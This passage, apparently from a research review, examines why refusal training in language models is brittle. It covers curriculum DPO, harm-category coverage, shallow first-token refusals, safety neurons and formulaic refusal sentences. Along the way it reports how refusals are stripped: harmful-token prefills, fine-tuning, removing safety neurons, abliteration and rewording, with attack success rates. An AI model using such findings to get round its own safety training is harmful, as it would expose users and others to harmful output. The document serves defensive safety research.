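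After ordinary DPO, the models ranked 83.6% to 88.9% of held-out pairs correctly, and their harmful response rate on AdvBench, SORRY-Bench and HEx-PHI averaged 23.5%. Kumar and colleagues would also have needed the harmful response rate on held-out prompts from the training source to calculate a generalisation gap, because these two figures measure different things.

The comparison of harm categories is more informative because it uses the same measure and judge throughout. GPT-4o-mini assigned every training and test prompt to one of eleven harm categories or to "other". The rates below combine all three models.

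| Category | Share of training prompts | Share of test prompts | Harmful response rate, ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment, violence | 27.4% | 17.3% | 7.1% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 11.4% | 8.3% |
| Other, not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 4.4% | 51.8% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 7.6% | 32.6% |
| Fraud, deception | 2.5% | 6.4% | 36.2% |
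| Malware, cyberattacks | 2.1% | 11.8% | 24.2% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 3.9% | 19.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 3.9% | 43.5% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 3.2% | 42.3% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Seven harm categories each make up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together they account for 14% of the training prompts and 39% of the test prompts. The models gave harmful answers to 29.7% of the test prompts in these categories, compared with 16.5% in the more common ones.

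Some of that difference may come from the categories themselves. A model might answer requests for political campaign material or medical advice because they look innocuous, however many examples it has seen. The breakdown also omits rates before training, so it doesn't show whether the scarce categories started out worse. As a rough check, the scarce categories come to about 27% without political campaigning and professional advice, and the common ones come to about 14% without "other", so a gap remains.

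Scarcity still only loosely predicts how badly the models do on a category. They gave no harmful answers about child sexual abuse, the scarcest category, but did almost as badly on illegal activity, one of the two most common, as on malware. Every category appeared in the training data, and even 2.1% of the pairs is about 150 examples, so the experiments test thin coverage and don't show what happens when a category is absent.

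### From easy pairs to hard ones

Their remedy, Staged-Competence, is a form of curriculum learning, in which training starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones. The first step is to score each pair for difficulty. The abliterated model answers the prompt, and a small sentence encoder turns this answer and the two answers in the pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The score for pair $i$ is

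$$s_i = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{w}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{l}),$$

where $e_{\hat{y}}$, $e_w$ and $e_l$ are the lists for the model's own answer, the safe answer and the unsafe answer. The cosine is close to 1 when two lists are very similar. If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.7 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the score is 0.2 and the pair is fairly easy. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.8, the score is −0.4 and the pair is hard. The scores are rough, since each depends on one randomly sampled answer and the encoder reads only the first 256 tokens.

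Training then has three stages, one for each third of the ranked pairs, starting with the easiest. Within a stage, each batch comes from a pool that grows over time. At step $t$ of $T$, the pool contains the easiest fraction $c(t)$ of that stage's pairs:

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}.$$

With $c_0 = 0.01$, the pool starts with the easiest 1% of pairs and grows to half of them after a quarter of the stage and about 71% at the midpoint, so harder pairs enter more and more slowly.

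At the end of the first and second stages, a copy of the newly trained model replaces the reference model. Each stage makes five passes over a third of the data, so the total number of training steps is the same as in ordinary DPO. The exception was Yi, which Kumar and colleagues trained for four passes per stage because five slightly lowered the quality of its answers.

The growing pool changes how often each pair appears, as well as the order. If every batch is a random draw from the pool, a pair at position $d$ in its stage (0 for the easiest, 1 for the hardest) appears about $10(1-d)$ times over five passes. The easiest pairs appear about ten times, those in the middle five times, and the hardest almost never. In ordinary DPO, every pair appears five times. Any benefit could therefore come from repeating easy pairs or neglecting hard ones, and a run with the same frequencies in random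 order would help separate these effects from the effect of order. A run from hard to easy would also be useful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), for example, builds its training sets around the prompts that are hardest for the model.

### What each part contributed

Staged-Competence reduced the average harmful response rate across the three outside benchmarks from 23.5% to 9.9%. The other curricula in the comparison use only some of its parts.

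| Training | Reference model | Choice of pairs | LLaMA | Qwen | Yi | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Fixed | Random | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Fixed | Fixed order, easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Sqrt-Competence | Fixed | Growing pool | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Replaced between stages | Random within each stage | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
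| Staged-Competence | Replaced between stages | Growing pool within each stage | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

The growing pool lowered the average by 9 to 10 points whether or not the reference model changed. The stages and new reference models together lowered it by about 4 points, with or without a growing pool. However, most of the pool's advantage came from Qwen, where it lowered the average by about 20 points, compared with 2 to 6 on the other two models. Qwen's results also varied most between seeds. With ordinary DPO, its rate on AdvBench had a standard deviation of 10 points. The 4 points can't be credited to the new reference models alone, because every run that changed the reference model also divided the data into stages.

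Accuracy at ranking held-out pairs from the training source poorly predicted these differences. All five methods scored within roughly 3 points of one another on each model. Curri-DPO had the highest accuracy on Qwen, at 89.2%, but its harmful response rate on outside prompts was more than twice that of Staged-Competence.

Staged-Competence also lowered the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. A general rise in refusals can't easily explain the gains, since the models refused fewer than 2% of XSTest's harmless prompts.

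The harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the scarce categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. These drops are almost the same in proportion, 75% and 73%, although Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the scarce categories had the larger absolute drop, 22 percentage points against 12. Prompts in scarce categories were still about 1.7 times as likely to get a harmful answer as those in common ones, nearly the same ratio as before. The curriculum seems to have improved refusals generally, with no particular benefit for harms that the training data barely covered.

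GPT-4o-mini also graded the test answers, so Kumar and colleagues checked it against two human annotators on 200 answers. It agreed with them on 93%, but 13 of the 100 answers it had judged safe were harmful. Kumar and colleagues argue that these misses make their improvement look smaller than it is, because ordinary DPO produces more harmful answers for the judge to miss. That holds if the judge misses the same share of each model's harmful answers. But if 13% of each model's supposedly safe answers were harmful, the average harmful rates would be about 33% for ordinary DPO and 22% for their method, and the improvement would shrink from nearly 14 points to about 12.

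### Fewer pairs and larger collections

Staged-Competence did better on all three outside benchmarks with 75% of the training pairs than ordinary DPO did with all of them. Kumar and colleagues tested this on LLaMA and Qwen, with one run per setting and a slightly different split of the data.

| Training | LLaMA, outside prompts | Qwen, outside prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, all pairs | 23.6% | 32.9% |
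| Staged-Competence, 50% of pairs | 12.3% | 46.0% |
| Staged-Competence, 75% of pairs | 10.3% | 16.1% |
| Staged-Competence, all pairs | 11.4% | 4.0% |

The amount of data in this range hardly mattered for LLaMA but seems to have mattered a great deal for Qwen. But single runs are unreliable here, since Qwen's rate with all pairs was 4.0% in this experiment and 13.3% in the main one. There are also no runs of ordinary DPO with less data, so it isn't clear how much worse it would have done with 75% of the data.

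Kumar and colleagues built a larger dataset of 45,175 pairs from BeaverTails by matching safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt. After ordinary DPO on this set, LLaMA gave harmful answers to 72.2% of outside prompts and Qwen to 58.5%, far more than after training on the 10,931 cleaned pairs. Staged-Competence lowered these rates to 65.6% for LLaMA and 23.2% for Qwen, again in single runs.

This is good evidence that the number of pairs is not the main cause of brittle refusals. The larger set has only 4,617 distinct prompts, with nearly ten pairs for each, and its labels appear to be noisier. Both models ranked only 61% to 63% of its held-out pairs correctly. On Qwen, Staged-Competence did about as well with half of these pairs (24.4%) as with all of them. Kumar and colleagues suggest that their method becomes more data-efficient as the dataset grows. A simpler explanation is that randomly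 removing half the pairs still leaves most of the prompts.

The experiments also covered Qwen models of three sizes, with one run for each. Compared with ordinary DPO, Staged-Competence lowered the harmful response rate by 1.6 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. The gap grew mainly because ordinary DPO did much worse on the larger models. The 8-billion-parameter version came from a different developer than the two smaller ones, so differences in how the developers removed refusals may also have contributed. Nobody has tested Staged-Competence on models above 9 billion parameters or with full fine-tuning.

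### Moving further from the starting model

Replacing the reference model loosens the tie to the starting model. DPO's ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. If the reward $r$ stays the same over three stages and each stage reaches its ideal solution, the final model is

$$\pi^{(3)}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{3r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

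where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. This is the same end point as a single stage with $\beta$ divided by three. The stages use different pairs, so this is only an approximation, but it fits the observation that the gap between safe and unsafe answers grew to about 2.5 times that of ordinary DPO.

Generalisation still improved, which counts somewhat against the view that DPO needs stronger restraint. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) take that view in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, where they attribute DPO's decline over long training to drift from the reference model.

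In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) had already found that a model's quality doesn't depend only on its distance from the starting model. They updated the reference model during DPO on HH-RLHF and compared the results with ordinary DPO over a range of $\beta$ values. Close to the starting model, the two methods did equally well. Further away, the models trained with updated references got better scores from a GPT-4 judge at the same distance, so lowering $\beta$ in ordinary DPO wasn't a substitute for updating the reference.

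They argue that the loss in ordinary DPO flattens as the margin grows, so a model that has begun to assign less probability to the preferred answers may not recover. Updating the reference model resets the margin to zero and restores the slope. In their trial with HH-RLHF, both the preferred and the dispreferred answers kept more probability with updated references, so less had moved to answers outside the data. Updating the reference model would counter likelihood displacement more than overfitting.

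Frequent updates to the reference model did harm, though. When Gorbatovski and colleagues replaced the reference every 1,024 steps while training a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the trained model won 42.8% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 34.6%. When they replaced it every 64 steps, the trained model won 29.6% and lost 51.0%. Some restraint was evidently still useful, as the damage to Yi's answers after five passes per stage also suggests.

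The choice of starting model may explain much of the remaining puzzle. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes "premature satisfaction", a problem that arises when the reference model prefers the worse answer. Suppose the reference gives the unsafe answer a log-probability 60 higher than the safe one, and training cuts that gap to 10. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward margin is then 5, and the pair's gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.007. Yet the unsafe answer is still about 22,000 times as likely as the safe one. If the current model becomes the reference, the weight returns to 0.5.

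Abliterated models probably prefer the unsafe answer in many pairs, since they gave harmful answers to most outside prompts before training. Keeping the trained model close to such a reference also keeps it close to those harmful answers, so doing this makes more sense when the reference is already safe. After ordinary DPO, the original versions of the three models gave harmful answers to at most 6.7% of the prompts in any benchmark, which left little room for a curriculum to help.

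Yuan and colleagues propose a narrower fix. Their loss ignores the reference model on pairs where that model gives the worse answer a higher probability, and uses it on the rest. This loss beat ordinary DPO on general instruction-following, but those tests don't measure refusals. The curriculum experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout. Running ordinary DPO with a smaller $\beta$ would show whether the abliterated models needed new reference models or only a weaker constraint keeping them close to a bad starting point.

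### Other unfamiliar harms, languages and styles

Few studies have trained a model to refuse some kinds of harm and tested it on others missing from the training data. In the TRIDENT experiments, SFT on two of 14 categories made a model safer on the rest, though less so than training on all 14. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports a similar result for direct edits to a model's weights. Edits that made a model refuse one group of harms in SORRY-Bench also affected neighbouring groups, most strongly in larger models with better safety training, which already had refusals that the edits could use.

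Work on models' internal activity helps explain why refusals carry over from one harm category to another. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers of that activity, leaving out each of BeaverTails' 14 harm categories in turn. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly in the omitted category, even after transfer from one model to another. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights chosen with prompts from one category, tested the model on a different one, and concluded that different types of harm share a mechanism.

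The internal representations of refusal for different harm categories overlap only partly. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated, for each harm category, the direction in internal activity that separates refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Estimates from the same category agreed closely, typically with a cosine of at least 0.95, while estimates from different categories agreed less. This fits the curriculum results, in which models also refused prompts from the scarce categories, but less reliably.

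*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, that in languages with little training data, models represent the harmfulness of a request but fail to act on it. If so, safety data in those languages would mainly need to teach models to act on what they already represent.

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested unfamiliar styles by taking 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removing phrases such as "create a list of", leaving only the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 gave harmful answers more often when the phrase was present. The comparison is flawed because a bare subject such as "chemical warfare agents" doesn't ask for anything, so a model has less reason to give a harmful answer.

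Their training experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless instructions that all asked for a list, or all asked for a poem. The model became much more likely to answer harmful requests written in the same style. Safety examples added to the fine-tuning data helped most when they had that style too. Refusals learned in one style therefore gave weaker protection in another, even though the harmful subjects were the same.

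Requests to use software tools are another unfamiliar area, with mixed results. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using 55 file-system tasks and tested them on eight other kinds of tool. Attacks on the undefended agents succeeded 41.0% to 63.4% of the time, and one defence cut this to between 15.9% and 33.6%. In *MCP Safety Training*, Halloran (2025) studied harmful tool requests worded in a neutral, friendly way, which models with ordinary safety training rarely refused. He then ran DPO with 1,035 such requests and an equal number of harmless ones. Even the best model still failed to refuse about two thirds of the harmful test requests in all ten attempts. The test requests came from the same source as the training requests, so the model more likely learned too little than overfitted.

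## Refusals that depend on the first few words or a few neurons

The experiments so far tested refusals on unfamiliar prompts. A model can also fail on familiar ones if its answer doesn't start as a refusal, or if something disturbs the small part of the network that its refusals depend on. Both weaknesses are easy to mistake for overfitting because they suggest that safety training teaches something narrow.

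### The first few tokens

The best-known evidence comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared safety-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the base versions, which had only been through pretraining. They took the 330 harmful instructions in HEx-PHI, obtained a harmful answer to each, and went through these answers one token at a time. At position $k$, both models received the instruction $x$ and the tokens of the harmful answer before that point, $y_{<k}$. The researchers then measured how much the models' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

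$$D_k = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} \pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{safe}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})},$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models make the same predictions. Suppose that only two first tokens are possible, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a helpful answer. If the base model refuses with probability 0.1 and the safety-trained one with probability 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76.

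For both models, the divergence between the safety-trained version and its base model was far higher at the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

The comparison covers all training after pretraining, including general chat training, so not all of the divergence comes from safety training. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found the same fading in answers unrelated to safety.

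A second experiment gives more direct evidence that the opening words of an answer matter. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the base Gemma model to 85.4%. When Qi and colleagues made every answer begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The safety-trained versions scored 0% and 2.1% without the forced opening. Base models have evidently learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training can achieve most of this reduction by teaching them to start one.

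### Why the shortcut satisfies the loss

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the first token of a harmful answer becomes almost impossible, the whole answer does too, even if the model would still readily complete it when given that first token.

DPO allows the same shortcut. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of each of the first five tokens of an unsafe answer by 6 and changes nothing else. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward margin is 3 and the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.05, although hundreds of later tokens may be as likely as before.

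Ordinary safety data do little to stop refusals from depending on the first few words. Qi and colleagues point out that people who write answers for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded for its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a bad opening for training to penalise.

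*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result for both SFT and DPO. It proves that, under its assumptions, tokens late in the answer contribute very little to the gradient at every training step, so the model stays close to the base model there. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes shallow refusals to gradients that concentrate on early tokens, and describes learning at later positions as incomplete. On that account, the problem is closer to underfitting than to overfitting, because the model has not fitted part of its training task well enough.

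### Training on answers that start badly

The first remedy that Qi and colleagues tested changes the data. A recovery example contains a harmful instruction $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and then a refusal $r$. The text is incoherent, since it breaks off in the middle of a harmful sentence and declines the request, but it teaches the model to refuse from a position that ordinary safety data never cover. The loss is

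$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\right].$$

The second term trains the model on harmless Alpaca instructions $x'$ and its own earlier answers $y'$ to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The value of $k$ is 0 half the time, which gives a normal refusal, and otherwise a random number from 1 to 100. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2.

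Qi and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, making ten passes over 256 harmful instructions. The table gives the share of test cases that ended in a harmful answer.

| Test | Original model | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer already begins with 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Answer already begins with 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automated jailbreaks, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
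| Automated jailbreaks, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Worst answer over many sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens. Despite the risk of memorisation from ten passes over 256 examples, the improvement carried over to instructions that weren't in the training data and to harmful answers written by a different model. Because $k$ changed at random, the model rarely saw the same example twice, which may have helped. The result also fits the earlier trials in which a few hundred examples of the right kind worked better than thousands of the wrong kind.

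General helpfulness fell slightly, with the win rate against an older OpenAI model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that test doesn't measure over-refusal. Qi and colleagues compared the new model only with the original, not with one given the same extra training on ordinary refusals. Extra training alone seems unlikely to explain why the new model recovers from bad openings, but it could explain part of the improvement against automated jailbreaks.

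### Holding the opening in place during later fine-tuning

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, later fine-tuning can remove them by changing very little. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, summarising dialogues and writing database queries. After ten training steps, its harmful response rate had risen from 1.5% to 22.1% with the dialogue task and 13.6% with the query task. After more than 600 steps, the rates were only slightly higher, at 25.5% and 14.9%.

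They suggest that the model had learned to open its helpful answers with stock phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The new data began with the answer itself, so the first tokens were surprising and produced very large gradients, which may have also disrupted the openings of refusals. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the timing.

Their second remedy is a loss for this later fine-tuning that limits change at chosen positions:

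$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma(\beta_t\delta_t), \qquad \delta_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, and $\delta_t$ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the token at position $t$. Each token's gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by $2\sigma(-\beta_t\delta_t)$. This weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely. It shrinks faster when $\beta_t$ is larger. If training has raised a token's log-probability by 1.5, the weight is about 0.09 with $\beta_t = 2$ and 0.93 with $\beta_t = 0.1$. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

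They also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up. Their main comparison used warm-up with the constrained loss but not with ordinary SFT, though an appendix separates the effect of warm-up from that of the loss. The figures are harmful response rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 1.5%.

| Later fine-tuning | Dialogue summaries | Database queries | Arithmetic problems | Harmful examples |
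|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.4% | 15.4% | 3.3% | 88.9% |
| Ordinary SFT with warm-up | 3.8% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 89.4% |
| Constrained loss | 23.1% | 2.0% | 3.1% | 29.1% |
| Constrained loss with warm-up | 3.2% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% |

With harmless fine-tuning data, warm-up alone prevented nearly all of the damage, and the constrained loss added at most a point. With harmful data, warm-up alone did nothing, but the constrained loss made a very large difference. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models might therefore want both, though the loss protects refusals only while the company controls the training.

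The choice of positions mattered as well. With $\beta_t = 0.1$ everywhere, the rate after fine-tuning on harmful examples was 86.2%. With $\beta_t = 2$ everywhere, it was 0.5%, but the model could hardly learn anything new, and its accuracy after training on arithmetic problems was 2.1% instead of 41.7%. Applying the strong constraint only to the opening gave an arithmetic accuracy of 37.4%, a loss of about 4 points, while Gemma lost nothing. Constraining just five tokens preserved most refusals, which is good evidence that refusals depend on the opening.

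Training on recovery examples also helped the model keep refusing after later fine-tuning. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the model trained with recovery examples gave harmful answers to 2.1% of prompts, compared with 23.4% for the original. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the rate for the model trained with recovery examples was still 55.2%. Combining recovery examples with the constrained loss didn't give consistently better results than the constrained loss alone.

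### Later measurements of depth

In their curriculum experiments, Kumar and colleagues found that Staged-Competence suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 of the answer about 2.7 times as strongly as ordinary DPO (9.0 against 3.3 on their measure). This may not mean that the method specifically deepens refusals, because the overall gap between safe and unsafe answers grew by almost as much.

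*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request, commits to a decision and then replies. It diverges from the model without safety training throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision and less afterwards. This moves the critical point away from the first words, but the reply still depends heavily on the decision. When the researchers overwrote the decision, they could make the reply safer or less safe.

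A model that has begun a harmful answer may already have the information it needs to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity at intervals of 25 tokens, up to 500 tokens into an answer. Harm was easy to detect even deep into the text when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn was inserted, but much harder to detect from the tokens of the answer itself. A model may therefore still represent its answer as harmful while continuing it, much as models do with harmful requests in languages that are scarce in their training data.

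### A small share of the network

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) offers a general explanation of why so little needs to change, extending the LIMA hypothesis about style to safety. Li and Kim argue that a model that can carry out harmful requests already has the necessary knowledge, so safety training only has to teach it whether to comply or refuse, along with a few standard ways of refusing. If the task is that simple, a small part of the network might be enough for it.

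To test this, they removed groups of neurons (a network's computing units) and measured the effect on safety and general ability. They classified only 1.3% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 1.4% of those in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as serving safety alone. Removing these neurons raised the Llama 3 model's average rate of harmful answers from 15.5% to 86.5%, but lowered its average score on general tests only from 61.2% to 57.6%. Most other neurons contributed to both safety and general ability.

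Li and Kim then tried to protect refusals during fine-tuning on Alpaca by freezing the safety units, plus another 6% of the network that served both purposes. Llama 2's harmful response rate on HEx-PHI rose from 0.3% to 7.2% with freezing and to 16.1% without it. Llama 3's rose from 3% to 19.4% with freezing and to 23% without it. Freezing should have helped more if refusals depended entirely on the frozen units. Changes elsewhere in the network can presumably alter the inputs to those units and how later layers use their outputs.

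Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without safety training. They used 100 harmful prompts that the first model refused and the second answered. Copying the weights of all the feed-forward layers, which process each token's representation separately, made the second model refuse 61 of them. Copying the attention layers, which combine information across tokens, made it refuse 8. Copying the best single block of four feed-forward layers, a seventh of the total, made it refuse only 13.

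So a small part of the network can be necessary for refusals without being sufficient for them. Zong and colleagues describe refusals as localised. That is a fair description of the difference between feed-forward and attention layers, but their results also show that much of the network takes part.

The model with all the copied feed-forward weights also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts. Zong and colleagues had selected prompts on which the two original models disagreed, so this isn't a normal over-refusal rate. Copying only six of the seven blocks restored slightly more refusals of harmful prompts (64) and caused fewer refusals of harmless ones (23), so the blocks' effects don't simply add up.

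### Concentration without a gap

Shallow refusals, or refusals that depend on a few neurons, are not by themselves evidence of overfitting, because a model could refuse training prompts and held-out prompts in the same way. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, the safety-trained models' refusals were shallow but still generalised well to plain HEx-PHI requests, and the models gave harmful answers to at most 2.1% of them.

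Refusals that depend on only a few neurons might suggest that the model has learned a simple general rule, since memorising many separate examples usually takes more capacity. Such a rule can be fragile when someone alters the network, even if it isn't overfitted to the training prompts.

Shallow refusals resemble a failure of coverage in the safety data. These data seldom contain half-finished harmful answers, so a harmful opening can differ from the training examples as much as a new style of prompt does. Recovery examples help because they add this missing case, just as varied disguises helped in the TRIDENT experiments. More examples of ordinary refusals would not add it.

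To connect concentration with overfitting, researchers would need to measure the token-by-token divergence on both the original safety-training prompts and held-out ones, then check whether the model still refuses after a harmful opening more often on the training prompts. Qi and colleagues couldn't have made this comparison for Llama 2 because they didn't have its safety data.

### Addition by Subtraction

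Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to make refusals depend on more of the network. Their method ranks the neurons most closely connected with refusals, about 5% of those in the layers it examines, then freezes them all and switches off the most important fifth. During DPO training, it switches off another fifth every 200 steps, until the rest of the network has to produce refusals without any of them. It then restores the original neurons, so the model has both its old safety mechanism and whatever has developed elsewhere.

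The training data were 1,000 random pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with 850 Alpaca instructions and 150 harmless XSTest prompts to preserve ordinary behaviour. For the harmless prompts, the dispreferred answer was a standard refusal, which discourages over-refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko used the PKU-SafeRLHF preferences unchanged, so filtering the pairs as Kumar and colleagues did might well improve the results.

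To test each trained model, the researchers searched again for its safety neurons and removed them. The first result below is a StrongREJECT score from 0 to 1, where higher means more harmful. The second is the share of reworded harmful requests from SORRY-Bench that the model fulfilled, averaged over ten kinds of rewording. Each cell shows the figures before and after training.

| Model | Harm score, safety neurons removed | Reworded harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
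|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 41.6% → 13.2% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 48.3% → 17.8% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 53.1% → 33.0% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 68.8% → 27.2% | 3% → 1% |

Removing three times as many neurons raised the harm scores only to between 0.25 and 0.39. Two other ways of disabling refusals inside the network also became much less effective, including one that the training hadn't targeted at the level of neurons. This makes it less likely that the models had just adapted to one method of finding neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how widely the new refusals were distributed, and they didn't test harmful fine-tuning.

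General ability changed little on most tests. The largest losses were 3.7 points on a set of science questions for Llama-3-8B and 3.2 points on MMLU for Llama-3.2-3B, while all four models improved by 9 to 14 points on a test of truthfulness. The low over-refusal rates are less reassuring because they come from 100 XSTest prompts, and the training data included the other 150 harmless prompts from XSTest. The rates therefore measure how the models handle familiar kinds of harmless request. Each prompt also counts for a full percentage point, so the changes are too small to interpret.

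On Gemma, ordinary DPO on the same data gave a harm score of 0.52 after removal. Switching off random neurons during training gave 0.50, switching off all the safety neurons at once gave 0.38, and switching them off gradually gave 0.23. Ordinary DPO therefore accounts for about two fifths of the improvement from 0.71 to 0.23, and the gradual schedule for much of the rest.

The breakdown doesn't include the reworded requests, which matter more for everyday use. Without a figure for ordinary DPO on those requests, it is unclear how much of the fall from 41.6% to 13.2% comes from spreading refusals across the network and how much from training on another 1,000 preference pairs.

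The length of training also mattered. The harm score was 0.45 with one pass over the data, 0.23 with two and 0.32 with four. Overfitting might explain the rise between two passes and four, but the result comes from a single model, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do not report the refusal rates on the training prompts that would confirm it.

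## Fixed refusal sentences compared with answers that explain

Safety data often teach a model to answer thousands of different harmful requests in nearly the same words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes refusals easy to lose in later training. They gave 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless BeaverTails instructions to two safety-trained models and counted how often answers began with the same five words. The most common opening appeared in about 1% of answers to harmless instructions, but in over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began half of its answers to harmful instructions with "I cannot provide information".

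Zhang and colleagues call this kind of habit an outlier mode. The answers hardly vary with the request, and they are improbable under the model as it was before safety training. They measure improbability by perplexity,

$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $L$ the number of tokens in the answer. If the model gives every token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every token a probability of one hundredth, the perplexity is 100.

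### Learning a refusal like any other string

Zhang and colleagues tested whether models learn refusals the way they learn arbitrary strings. They trained a model on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. In one run, the target answer to every harmful prompt was the same refusal. In a second, it was the same fluent sentence on an unrelated subject. In a third, each prompt had its own natural answer. They then measured how closely the wording of the model's answers matched the targets.

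The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 steps. Its answers matched the natural targets much less closely, but closeness is a poor measure of how well it learned them, because there are many good ways to word an explanation.

The model also learned to give the fixed refusal to held-out harmful prompts about as quickly as to the training prompts, which is evidence against simple overfitting. Zhang and colleagues write that the model "overfits" a brittle behaviour, but the behaviour they describe transfers well to new prompts and then disappears in later training. The held-out prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar kinds of request.

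They also compared how each kind of answer would initially change the model's weights. For the same four harmful prompts, they computed the gradient of the loss at the output layer, without updating the model. The gradient norm measures how strongly an answer would change the weights, and the cosine measures how closely the gradient's direction matches that of the fixed refusal.

| Target answer | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal |
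|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Fixed unrelated string | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Natural answer for each prompt | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

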